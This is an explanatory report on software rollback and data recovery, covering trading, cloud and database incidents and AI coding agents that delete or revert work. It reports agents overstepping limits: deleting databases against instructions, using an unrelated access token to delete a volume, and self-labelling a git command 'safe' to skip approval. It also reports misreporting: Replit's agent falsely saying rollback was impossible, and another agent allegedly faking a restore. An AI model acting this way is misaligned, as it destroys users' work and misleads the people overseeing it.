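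None of these steps would have reversed the trades. Other investors had bought or sold the shares, and Knight had to close its positions at whatever price it could get. Its trades had also moved the market. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, so undoing the harm to the first group would have meant taking money from the second.

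In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges. According to the order, having someone double-check the installation could have prevented the event. A second check would have revealed the missed server, but the old version would still have been unsafe to return to.

### When old code meets new data

Knight's old code failed because it gave the flag a different meaning. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, guidance by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a general problem in which two software versions may each work on their own, but moving between them can cause a failure.

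According to AWS, the most common obstacle to rollback is a change in the way programs store or exchange data. For example, once a new version has written compressed files that the old version can't read, engineers can't simply reinstall the old version.

The change can be as small as one number. Two servers may send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and close the connection if a signal is late. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, a server with the old version will close its connection to a server that is working normally. This problem occurs during updates as well as rollbacks, because large services update a few servers at a time and both versions run at once.

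AWS avoids the problem with a *two-phase deployment*. In the Prepare phase, engineers install a version that can read both the old and the new format but still writes the old one. Once every server has that version, the Activate phase begins and the servers start writing the new format.

Suppose a shop's website runs on four servers and stores 1,000 prices in whole dollars. The shop wants to charge $10.50 for a mug, so its developers decide to store prices in cents and label each one so that the software can tell the formats apart.

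| Version | Can read | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Dollars | Dollars |
| V2, for the Prepare phase | Dollars and cents | Dollars |
| V3, for the Activate phase | Dollars and cents | Cents |

If the developers went straight from V1 to V3, the first updated server might rewrite 40 prices in cents. The other three servers would still be running V1 and couldn't read those prices. If the developers rolled back the updated server, none of the four could read them. The rollback would spread the failure to the one server that had been working, as Knight's rollback spread its failure to working servers.

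Because the developers install V2 on all four servers first, they always have a safe version to return to. During the Prepare phase, they can go back to V1 because every price is still in dollars. During the Activate phase, they can go back to V2, which can read both the 40 new prices and the 960 old ones.

They can't go all the way from V3 to V1. They would first have to convert the 40 prices back to dollars, and V1 can't store $10.50. So AWS normally waits a few days between the phases to make sure nobody will need the original version again.

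The method also depends on the Prepare phase reaching every server. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers have the new version, which would have hidden Knight's mistake. The engineer who coordinated such a change for DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, checked every server at the end of each phase.

AWS is equally careful about removing old code. After the Activate phase, the website still has to read prices in dollars because 960 are still stored that way. The developers can remove the code that reads dollars only after they have rewritten all 960 prices.

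Knight could have deleted Power Peg from all eight servers in one release and reused its flag in a later one, instead of combining the two changes. Rolling back the later release would then have restored code in which the flag did nothing. Using a new flag would have been even simpler, provided the old code ignored flags it didn't recognize.

Some programs can avoid the two phases by preserving fields they don't recognize. Suppose a new version adds a colour to each product's record, and a server running the old version then changes the price. If the old version writes back only the fields it recognizes, it deletes the colour. AWS generally designs its software to preserve unknown fields, so an old version can run again without deleting what the new one added.

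### Testing the way back

A rollback changes a running system, just as a release does, but people test rollbacks less often. DynamoDB's engineers, quoted by Willison (2022), warn that a rollback may not return the system to its initial state. They therefore install each new version in a test environment, roll it back, and check that everything still works.

AWS describes three stages for such a test. Engineers update about half of the servers, then the rest, and then return all of them to the old version. Each stage lasts long enough for every scheduled job to run at least once. Two of AWS's test environments had missed faults because they never ran both versions together. One had only one server for each service, and the other updated all its servers at once to save time.

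After successfully rolling back a release in a region where it failed, engineers still have to decide what to do in other regions running the same release. AWS suggests considering a rollback there too, even if customers haven't noticed anything wrong. If the fault seems specific to one region, the others can keep the new release until a corrected version arrives. In either case, engineers need to be able to compare the old and new releases, including the external libraries they use.

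Engineers sometimes repair a service by restoring it to almost its previous state. On 25 February 2025, Microsoft accidentally deleted an entry from the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Some customers could no longer sign in automatically, and others couldn't sign in at all. Microsoft (2025) reports that engineers restored the name in just under two hours, but with an entry that pointed to another name instead of directly to an address. This fixed the problem for 94% of the affected customers.

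The remaining 6% used software that needed the original type of entry. Engineers learned from customer reports four hours later that these customers were still affected. They then restored the exact earlier configuration, and the last customers recovered 6 hours and 40 minutes after the others. The quick repair was worth making because it spared most people the wait, but the engineers thought it was complete, and their monitoring didn't show that some customers still had problems.

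### A last known good that was bad

Azure Front Door directs internet traffic to the websites of hundreds of thousands of customers and to many of Microsoft's own services. It has servers at more than 210 locations. When a customer changes a setting, such as which visitors to block, the new configuration has to reach every location. Customers expect this to take five to ten minutes.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes Microsoft's system for stopping bad configurations from spreading. Each change went to a few servers first and then to larger groups, moving on only while errors and delays stayed below strict limits. When a configuration had reached every site, the system saved it as the "last known good" version for automatic rollback.

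On 29 October 2025, the following happened:

1. Customers changed their settings while two versions of Microsoft's control software were in use, and this combination produced a faulty configuration.
2. Servers loaded the configuration and reported that it worked.
3. The system sent it to every site and saved it as the last known good.
4. The servers then cleared the previous configuration from memory. A bug in the code that tracked which data was still in use made their main process crash.

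The faulty configuration had therefore passed all its health checks and was in the snapshot that Microsoft kept for emergencies. The checks tested whether servers could load the configuration, but the crash came later, during the cleanup.

ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) recorded failures around the world from 15:45 UTC. At 17:26, Microsoft moved its management website off Front Door because customers and engineers needed it to deal with the outage. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, Microsoft began distributing the last known good configuration at 17:40, started recovering servers by hand at 18:45, and ended the outage at 00:05 the next day. ThousandEyes dates the start of the rollback to about 16:00, but it was observing from outside Microsoft, so 17:40 is more likely to be correct.

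According to Microsoft's December account of the Azure Front Door outage, the latest snapshot wasn't a working configuration, so engineers first needed a clean one. Early reports made the recovery sound like an ordinary rollback. InfoQ (2025) quoted Microsoft's first review, which attributed the outage to an inadvertent configuration change, and ThousandEyes wrote that the solution was to return to the previous working configuration.

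Microsoft's engineers don't explain in that account how they produced the configuration they redeployed. The most detailed description is in mohitmishra786's blog post *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, which says that engineers removed the faulty customer entries from the newest snapshot by hand instead of using an older one. They did this, according to the post, because sending out an older version would have involved more changes and might have overloaded the sites that still worked. The post is weak evidence because it gives the wrong year for the outage, and its timings imply that the redeployment started at about 19:30, almost two hours after the time Microsoft gives.

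If the description is right, the engineers were aiming for the harm-removed state. Removing a few entries keeps customers' other recent changes, as long as one customer's configuration doesn't depend on another's. But the edited configuration has never run anywhere, so it lacks the main advantage of an ordinary rollback.

### Why the return took hours

Recovery required more than a good configuration. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that each server translates customers' settings into a form it can read quickly and keeps the results. After a crash, a server can normally reuse these results and recover in about an hour. On 29 October, another defect made the servers discard them. Translating hundreds of thousands of configurations again took about four and a half hours.

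Microsoft has since changed Azure Front Door so that one customer's bad configuration no longer causes a server to discard everyone else's. It also decided to load busy customers' configurations first and the rest when someone visits those customers' websites. With both changes, it aimed to recover all sites within about ten minutes.

Microsoft also blocked customers from changing their configurations until 5 November while it added safeguards. The block protected the restored state but also prevented legitimate changes for that week.

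A smaller Front Door outage on 9 October had a different cause. The protection system had correctly stopped a faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed it during a manual cleanup, which let the configuration spread further. Microsoft now requires cleanup work to pass through the same stages as any other change.

Cloudflare, which also carries traffic for many websites, had an easier recovery from its outage on 18 November 2025. A database change had added duplicate entries to a file used for detecting bots. This made the file larger than Cloudflare's software allowed, and the software crashed. Cloudflare says its engineers stopped producing new copies of the file, distributed an earlier good one and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing normally about three hours after the failures began.

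Cloudflare's bad file crashed servers when they loaded it, so an earlier file that had loaded successfully was a reliable choice. Going back to it also lost little, because Cloudflare normally replaced the file every few minutes and it contained no customer settings. Front Door's snapshot had loaded successfully too, but that didn't show it was free of the fault.

Automatically returning to a last known good configuration can work well when the stored copy is sound. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft restarted many network gateways at once, and an overloaded service couldn't send them their configurations. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the affected gateways switched to copies stored on their own machines after about 30 minutes of failed attempts, then reconnected. The fault was in the delivery of configurations, so it hadn't damaged the stored copies.

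Microsoft updated paired gateways one at a time so that one could carry traffic while the other restarted. But the system marked the first gateway as healthy before it had recovered its configuration, then restarted the second, so some customers lost both.

### How long to wait before calling a version good

Brooker (2022) points out that releasing software gradually helps only if problems show up soon enough. Front Door's staged release couldn't catch a crash that happened after the last stage. A simple calculation shows how much a longer wait can help.

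Suppose hidden faults appear after six hours on average, and a fault that hasn't appeared yet is equally likely to do so in any coming minute. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of faults still unseen after t hours is

e^(−t/6)

Suppose also that customers make 100 legitimate changes an hour. If a snapshot counts as good only after a waiting period, it will lack the changes made during that period. The six hours and the 100 changes are hypothetical.

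| Wait | Hidden faults still unseen | Customer changes missing from the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 97% | 17 |
| 1 hour | 85% | 100 |
| 6 hours | 37% | 600 |
| 1 day | 2% | 2,400 |
| 2 days | 0.03% | 4,800 |

The average delay is six hours, but more than a third of the faults are still hidden at that point. The engineers would have to wait almost 28 hours for that share to fall to 1%.

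These figures are the share of faults that remain hidden, not the chance that a given version is faulty. If 2% of versions contain a hidden fault, a version that has run for an hour without trouble has a 1.7% chance of containing one. After a day without trouble, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,700.

A longer wait makes the snapshot safer but also older, so restoring it destroys more legitimate work. Engineers can reduce this conflict by keeping several snapshots of different ages. Front Door's system released a configuration and labelled it as good at the same time, but engineers can separate these steps. A customer's change can then take effect in ten minutes and still wait a day before it enters the emergency snapshot.

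Microsoft now runs some of its own critical services on a separate group of servers whose configuration is a day old, so that these servers can take over if the newest configuration fails. If hidden faults behaved as in the example, about 98% of them would have appeared within that day.

The calculation fails when a fault depends on an event instead of on time. Knight began installing its new code five days before the market opened on 1 August. If faults took six hours on average to appear, only about two in a billion would stay hidden that long. But the missed server couldn't fail until flagged orders arrived, and none did before that morning. Brooker therefore suggests measuring the wait in requests as well as hours. Counting requests would have helped Knight only if staff had counted flagged orders separately.

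Engineers can also make hidden faults appear sooner. If the average delay fell from six hours to ten seconds, waiting one minute would leave 0.2% of faults unseen. Microsoft changed Front Door so that servers finish processing a configuration before they report success, and it expects faults of this kind to appear within ten seconds. Each server also tries every configuration first in a separate process that handles no customer traffic. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave this process a deliberately faulty configuration. The process crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and customer traffic continued normally.

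These extra checks slow down configuration changes, which used to reach all sites in five to ten minutes. After the outage, they took about 45 minutes, and by March 2026 Microsoft had reduced that to about 20. A customer who needs to block an attack therefore has to wait longer for the new setting to take effect everywhere.

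## Deleted production databases and the choice among old backups

A *production database* is the live database that a service's users depend on. When someone deletes one by accident, people usually agree that the reference state is the one just before the deletion. Point-in-time recovery can restore that state if the operator has archived the database's log. An operator without such an archive has to choose among older copies, partial copies and records held by other companies.

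### GitLab's choice in 2017

GitLab.com is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives an unusually detailed account of how human error led to the deletion of data from the site's database. The site had one main database server and a second server that continuously copied it. On 31 January 2017, heavy load made the copying fall behind and then stop. Engineers had to empty the second server to restart the copying. At about 23:30 UTC, one of them ran the deletion on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB of data.

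On paper, GitLab had plenty of copies.

| Copy | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Second server | Engineers had already emptied it |
| Daily export to Amazon's storage service | The storage was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots by the cloud provider | GitLab had not enabled them for its database servers |
| Automatic snapshot for the test environment | Almost 24 hours old |
| Manual snapshot for the test environment | About 6 hours old |

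The export had been failing because its program was written for an older version of the database. Each failure triggered an e-mail, but the mail system rejected these messages because they weren't properly signed. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the hosting company Railway, calls a backup that nobody has ever restored "unverified". GitLab's export was worse than unverified because it had been failing.

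GitLab restored the manual snapshot because the only alternative would have lost almost a day of data. An engineer happened to have taken it at 17:20 to get fresh data for a test, and neither snapshot was meant for disaster recovery. GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts from the hours after 17:20. At the same rate, restoring the automatic snapshot, normally taken at 01:00, would have lost about 2,500 accounts. With the hourly snapshots that GitLab introduced afterwards, the loss would have been little more than 100 accounts.

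The test database made from the snapshot also lacked all *webhooks*, the automatic messages that tell other services when something happens in a project. GitLab removes them from test copies so that a test can't send real messages. Engineers built a second database from the same snapshot without removing the webhooks, then copied them across. The test environment used cheap, slow disks, so moving the data took around 18 hours.

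### A database older than the files beside it

GitLab keeps its Git repositories, which hold the code and its history, on separate servers, and these lost nothing. After the restore, the database described the site as it was at 17:20, while the repositories also contained work from later that evening, a combination that had never existed before. Some proposals to change a project's code appeared open although programmers had already merged them. Users could correct most of these database errors by sending new changes to the repository.

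The newer repositories also helped with repair. Projects created after 17:20 had no database entry, so GitLab recreated their entries from the surviving repositories. It could recreate them only in the most basic form, because the projects' discussions had existed only in the database.

GitLab also deliberately departed from the snapshot by raising every counter that numbers new records by 100,000, so that new records couldn't reuse numbers from the lost hours. Suppose a car rental firm restores a database that ends at booking 4,000, but customers hold confirmations numbered up to 4,600. If the counter continued from 4,000, the next customer would receive number 4,001, which an earlier customer already has in an e-mail. Restoring an exact copy would be wrong here, because the missing records still exist outside the database.

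### An agent's false report about rollback

Replit's AI agent builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, a community he founded for people who run software businesses. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. The app used the same database for testing and live data. The Stack, a technology news site, thought the word "production" overstated the status of what it took to be a quickly built pet project.

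The agent told Lemkin that rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes posts in which Lemkin reported that he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) wrote that he recovered the data manually, but his own posts are better evidence.

Anyone could have checked the agent's statement against published sources. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, the company that hosts Replit's databases, had explained that each Replit checkpoint covered the database as well as the code. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, also mentioned database changes. SaaStr describes the false report as deception but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a confident guess would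 explain the false report equally well. A user who believed the agent would have abandoned a usable copy and started retyping 2,400 records.

An agent can also err in the other direction, by claiming a restoration it didn't perform. *Incident 1673* in the AI Incident Database concerns a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 that reportedly caused a 33-minute outage. The developer ended the outage with a manual rollback. The agent then allegedly claimed that it had restored the service and fabricated records to support the claim. Google has not verified the report. In both cases, the person in charge could learn the truth only by looking outside the conversation, at the provider's documentation, the service itself, or the result of a trial restore.

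Lemkin had another reason to choose a checkpoint carefully. Before the deletion, he had complained that the agent was hiding bugs by creating fake data, so a checkpoint from the minute before the deletion might have restored invented records along with all the real ones. Replit's current documentation describes a tool that would help with this. It lets the owner of a production database read the tables as they were at an earlier second, normally within the past seven days, without changing anything, before deciding whether to restore.

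### Three months of missing bookings

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. News reports disagree about how an agent deleted its database, but the founder and the hosting company, Railway, have both published accounts. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's side. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's test environment and found that its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at Railway. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so one request deleted both the database and those backups in nine seconds.

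The agent had found the necessary access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Railway's engineer Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no narrower tokens, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

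The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, and PocketOS restored it. The next day, a Saturday, customers came to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and e-mail confirmations.

How much a stale backup is worth depends on how quickly its contents go out of date. Suppose the time between booking a car and collecting it averages two weeks and follows an exponential distribution. A backup that is d days old then contains this share of today's collections:

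e^(−d/14)

In an invented example, a backup from yesterday would have records for 93% of the customers at the counter, one from last week 61%, and one from 90 days ago 0.2%. The 90-day-old backup might still be an excellent source for the accounts of firms that had subscribed for five years. This suggests why PocketOS could run again on its old copy and still be unable to serve the customers at the counter.

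Rebuilding bookings from outside records can introduce errors of its own. Suppose a customer books a small car, pays a deposit, changes to a van by phone and later cancels, too late for a refund. Stripe's records show the payment, and the confirmation e-mail shows the small car. If the change and the cancellation were recorded only in the deleted database, the firm will hold a small car for a customer who has cancelled. A rebuilt booking is a good guess about what was once agreed, and the firm would do well to confirm it with the customer.

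Outside records can also conflict with the restored database. After PocketOS restored its records from three months earlier, Stripe went on billing newer subscribers who had no accounts in the restored database. PocketOS had no way to roll back Stripe's records, and Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

### When a newer copy turns up

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps extra backups at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not customers ask for them. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that PocketOS now has all its data.

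Crane was wrong that the newest recoverable copy was three months old, though he had good reason to believe it. He had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. An operator who has lost a database should ask the provider for help at once and keep asking, regardless of what the screen shows. Fortune (2026) reports a similar case in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost years of course data when Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a live system after a set-up mistake on a new laptop. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data.

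Rental firms with customers at the door couldn't wait for the better copy. But because PocketOS had restarted from the old one, it then had to merge the two. The recovered database presumably ended at the moment of deletion on Friday. It would lack anything the firms had entered over the weekend, and it would contain the originals of the bookings they had rebuilt by hand, so simply combining the databases would duplicate those bookings. Also, unless PocketOS had raised its counters as GitLab did, a booking made on Saturday could have the same number as a lost booking from February.

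Abdelwahab doesn't explain how PocketOS combined the two databases. Combining them is much easier if staff mark each rebuilt record when they enter it and note its source. When the originals return, staff can check whether anyone has changed the marked records since they were entered, then delete them.

### A live database mistaken for a disposable one

The evidence for a case from July 2026 is weaker, because the available accounts summarize a developer's post on Reddit. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was repairing the structure of a personal project's database with Prisma, a tool that can rebuild a database from a list of past changes to its structure. Prisma does this in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

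Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a report on a Russian security news site, adds that the project's list of changes was out of date. Prisma rebuilt the tables on the list, but the blog posts and access keys were not on it, so those two tables disappeared. An old list of changes is in effect a stale reference state for the database's structure. Restoring saved rows would not be enough in such a case, since some would have no table to go into.

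This agent, unlike Replit's, stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The backups contained only part of the content. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources, which was feasible for a site with nearly 130 main entries.

### An old copy, a partial copy or a reconstruction

The operators had different materials to work with.

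| Incident | Older copy | Newer copy | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Snapshot almost a day old | Snapshot 6 hours old; test database made from it lacked webhooks | Git repositories |
| Replit | – | Checkpoint of code and data | – |
| PocketOS | Backup three months old | Railway's offsite backup, found days later | Payments, calendars, e-mails |
| Opus 5 case | Backups of part of the content | – | Various other sources |

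An old but complete copy has the big advantage that its records are consistent with each other. For example, every booking in it belongs to a customer who is also in it. A newer, partial copy may contain bookings whose customers are missing, and software that expects those customers may fail or show the wrong thing. GitLab could safely use the newer copy because it knew exactly what was missing and could restore the webhooks without affecting anything else. If someone had deleted an unknown selection of rows from that copy, the older snapshot would have been a stronger option.

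Reconstructing data from other records works best as a supplement to a restored backup. Payment records can supply recent bookings, but they are a poor source for settings, permissions or the firm's own notes, which nobody outside the firm ever received. For most databases, it makes sense to restore the newest backup whose parts are consistent with each other, then add later records one kind at a time, starting with those that people need today. A small site whose content mostly exists elsewhere can be rebuilt without a backup.

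### Why the damaged database is worth keeping

Working out what to restore becomes harder if the operator writes the backup over the damaged database. Suppose the backup lists 1,000 customers and the live database has 940. An agent wrongly deleted 50 of the missing 60, and the other 10 had closed their accounts. Comparing the two copies reveals which 60 are missing, but only the live database's log can show who deleted each one. An operator who overwrites the database and its log will either leave out 50 real customers or restore 10 closed accounts.

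The damaged system may also hold the newest data. GitLab's engineer stopped the deletion partway, and an agent that deletes one table may leave the others untouched. PostgreSQL's manual tells operators to copy the damaged database first for this sort of reason, but people under pressure to restore service are likely to skip a step that can take hours.

Restoring an old backup can make it impossible to restore a newer one. Replit's documentation warns that a point-in-time restore replaces the live data and that the user can afterwards go further back, "but not forward". If an agent deletes a table at 14:30 and the owner restores to 10:00 to be safe, they can't then restore to 14:29. Railway's guide says that restoring a volume backup removes every backup made after it, so someone who tries the oldest backup first, perhaps because they trust it most, loses newer ones that might have been better.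 Railway does keep the replaced volume.

Rolling back an agent's workspace can remove another kind of evidence, the agent's own record of what it ran and deleted. When a Replit user returns an app under development to a checkpoint, the agent's memory goes back too. Soto presents this as an advantage, since the agent's knowledge then matches the code, but anyone who wants to trace the damage should save the conversation and the logs before rolling back.

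Railway's point-in-time recovery avoids most of these problems. It builds a new database alongside the original, which keeps running unchanged. The operator can compare the two and either switch the service to the new one or copy selected rows back into the old one. If an agent has deleted one table, copying its rows back comes close to selective undo, because the day's other work stays in place. The method requires storage for two databases, and someone still has to decide which rows to copy.

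## Coding agents that revert other people's work

After an agent deletes a table, an operator can build a second database and copy back only the missing rows. Coding agents often undo their mistakes much less selectively. They usually work in a folder that a programmer is also editing, and the quickest way to undo a mistake there is with *git*, a program that keeps the history of a project's files.

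Git stores a version of the files each time someone makes a *commit*. Edits saved after the last commit exist only in the folder. If an agent undoes its own mistake by restoring the last commit, it also deletes the programmer's uncommitted edits, and git usually has no copy of them.

### Two edits by the user and one by the agent

Suppose a shop's website reads its settings from a five-line file. The programmer has changed the delivery fee and the returns period but hasn't committed either change. The agent then wrongly changes the minimum order for free delivery from $50 to $5.

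| Line | Last commit | Folder before the repair | After restoring the last commit | After reversing only the agent's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening time | 09:00 | 09:00 | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| Delivery fee | $5 | $6 | $5 | $6 |
| Free delivery from | $50 | $5 | $50 | $50 |
| Returns period | 14 days | 30 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Language | English | English | English | English |

Both repairs correct the free-delivery line. Restoring the commit also reverses two changes the programmer made on purpose, the same interference that agents showed in the gridworlds. Reversing only the agent's line produces the harm-removed state.

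The last commit is easy to restore because it takes one command and the agent doesn't have to know which lines it changed. Restoring it is right if the folder had no uncommitted changes when the agent started and nobody else has edited it since. Otherwise the agent has to separate its own changes from the programmer's, and git doesn't help much with that. In this example, comparing the folder with the last commit would show three changed lines but not who changed them.

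The agent could find the old value of $50 in the last commit only because the programmer hadn't changed that line since. Suppose the programmer had raised it to $60 without committing, and the agent then changed it to $5. The commit would still contain $50, but the right value would be $60. The agent would have to find the $60 in its own log, which often includes the text of a file as it was before an edit.

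Restoring the last commit can also leave some of the agent's work behind. If the agent created a new file, git isn't tracking it yet, so the usual restore commands ignore it. The agent may then remove it with a cleanup command, which can also delete the programmer's new files.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of a coding model, warns that ordinary requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run dangerous commands. The table includes three of its examples and the two commands from users' complaints.

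| Command | What it does | What people can lose |
|---|---|---|
| `git restore` or `git checkout` with a file's name | Replaces the file with git's copy, usually the last committed version | Uncommitted edits to that file |
| `git reset --hard` | Returns every tracked file to a commit | Uncommitted edits to all those files |
| `git clean -xfd` | Deletes files and folders that git doesn't track, including those it has been set to ignore | New files and private local settings |
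| `git push --force` | Replaces the history in a shared copy of the project | Commits that colleagues had added |

Committed work is much safer than uncommitted work. Git normally keeps old commits for weeks after a reset, so a programmer who knows where to look can get them back.

### Two user reports

The following accounts come from users' posts on support forums. They show how these losses happen but not how common they are.

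In *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics (how can an AI Panic)*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding product, posted a conversation with the agent after it wiped their uncommitted work. The agent had run `git checkout` and marked the command as safe to run automatically, so the user never saw the usual request for approval. When the user asked about this, the agent replied that it had been trying to "quickly undo my own bad code generation".

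The agent gave that explanation afterwards, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if it wasn't the real one. But the reported loss matches the five-line example. The agent chose a reference state that excluded both its own bad code and the user's work.

The agent also told the user that it still had the exact changes it had wiped from three files, and offered to put them back. If that was true, the conversation contained a better reference state than git did. It's unclear from the post whether the user accepted. Replit's agent had been wrong about what its user could recover, so a sensible way to check such a claim would be to have the agent write the recovered text to a separate file first.

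The other report is about Cursor, the tool that PocketOS was using when it lost its database. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user describes giving the agent a list of changed files and telling it not to commit some of them. The agent ran `git restore` on files the user wanted it to leave alone. One of them contained several new bibliography entries, which the user couldn't recover from git or Cursor's history.

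The agent may have misunderstood the instruction. "Don't commit these files" normally means that the edits should stay in the folder and out of the next commit. Restoring the files keeps the edits out of the commit but also destroys them.

Another forum member replied that this probably wasn't a bug, since the command had run successfully. Git itself worked as intended, so a product can't catch this kind of damage by looking for error messages.

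A reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed that the agent had removed the changes and called this a known issue. It suggested three precautions:

- turning off the setting that lets the agent run commands without approval,
- committing or *stashing* changes before giving the agent a task that involves git,
- adding a written rule against destructive git commands.

Stashing stores uncommitted changes in git so that the programmer can reapply them later. Along with committing, it's the strongest of the three precautions, because the edits survive even if the agent runs the wrong command. But it protects only the edits made before the stash, so a programmer who keeps typing while the agent works will soon have unprotected edits again.

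Approval works only if the user recognises the danger in a short command like `git restore` and the agent can't skip the request. The Antigravity agent reportedly skipped it by labelling the command "safe" itself. A program that checks for uncommitted changes would be a better way to decide whether a command is safe. According to the reply on Cursor's behalf, a written rule reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

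### What a product's checkpoints restore

Many coding products keep their own checkpoints so a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation with the agent. The method a product uses to make a checkpoint determines what the checkpoint can restore.

One method is to save a copy of each file just before the agent's editing tool changes it. This takes little space, but it misses changes the agent makes through the *shell*, the program that runs typed commands. Suppose the agent edits 3 files with its editing tool and then runs a command that replaces a word in 40 others. Only the first 3 files were copied, so if the user reverts the agent's changes, those 3 return to their old text while the other 40 keep the new word, and the code may no longer run.

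The other method copies the whole folder at each step. The copy includes changes made through the shell, but it also includes everyone else's work up to that point. Restoring the copy erases whatever the programmer has done since, as restoring a commit does.

| Change made after the checkpoint | Restoring copies of the files the agent edited | Restoring a copy of the whole folder |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edits with its editing tool | Reverses them | Reverses them |
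| Agent's changes to other files through the shell | Leaves them | Reverses them |
| User's edits to the same files as the agent | Erases them | Erases them |
| User's edits to other files | Keeps them | Erases them |
| Changes outside the folder | Leaves them | Leaves them |

Neither method separates two people's edits within one file. In the five-line example, restoring a copy made just before the agent's edit would work well, because the copy would contain the programmer's two changes. If the programmer had made those changes after the agent's edit, restoring the copy would delete them.

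A copy of a project folder can't undo changes outside it, so those changes need separate protection. Replit, for example, includes an app's database in its checkpoints. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when people ran it with full access to their computers. The model mishandled the setting that gives the location of the user's home directory and wiped the directory. A copy of one project could not have restored the whole directory. If the product had kept its checkpoints there, they would have been deleted too, as were the backups that Railway stored on PocketOS's deleted volume.

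A checkpoint feature can also cause losses. In *Bug Report*, an Antigravity user describes pressing the button that should have returned the project to an earlier point in the conversation. The product offered to delete files the agent had created or changed since then, and removed them entirely if the user agreed. Another user wrote that this had happened to them twice in one day, but that they still had everything in git. A later forum reply said the problem should now be fixed.

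Deleting a file is correct if the file didn't exist at the chosen point. If it existed with different contents, the product should restore those contents. The report doesn't identify the cause, but this mistake is easy to make when a checkpoint stores only some files. If the software has no copy of a file, it may not be able to tell whether the file didn't exist at the time or just wasn't saved. A complete list of the files that existed at each checkpoint would let it distinguish the two cases, even without a copy of every file.

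### Training an agent to leave the user's edits alone

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the models behind Codex, its coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits by the user in the middle of a task. Those actions could have erased the user's work.

OpenAI changed the training of GPT-5.3-Codex in response. During reinforcement learning, a second model acted as a user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent was rewarded if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions telling the terminal version of Codex to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

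This reward trains an agent to show restraint but not to undo a mistake, because an agent could earn it by never reverting anything. In the five-line example, such an agent would keep the programmer's two changes but also leave free delivery at $5.

By April, OpenAI had added training that taught agents to revert their own changes after long sessions while protecting a simulated user's work, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The card gives three scores for four models, with 1 the best possible.

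| Model | Avoids destructive actions | User work preserved | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The avoidance score measures whether a model keeps the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. The other two scores come from difficult tests with long sessions, where the agent must remove its own work. OpenAI doesn't define these two exactly. Judging by their names and the description of the training, "user work preserved" means the user's edits survived, and "perfect reversion" means the agent also removed all of its own changes and nothing else.

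The avoidance score is a poor guide to how well an agent reverts its work. GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions more often than GPT-5.2-Codex but almost never reverted its work perfectly. An agent can score well on avoidance by leaving other people's edits alone while it works on something else, but to undo changes it has to delete some of the text in the folder and keep the rest.

Three possible responses to the error in the settings file show the difference.

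| Agent's response | User's edits survive | Agent's error is gone | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Restores the last commit | No | Yes | No |
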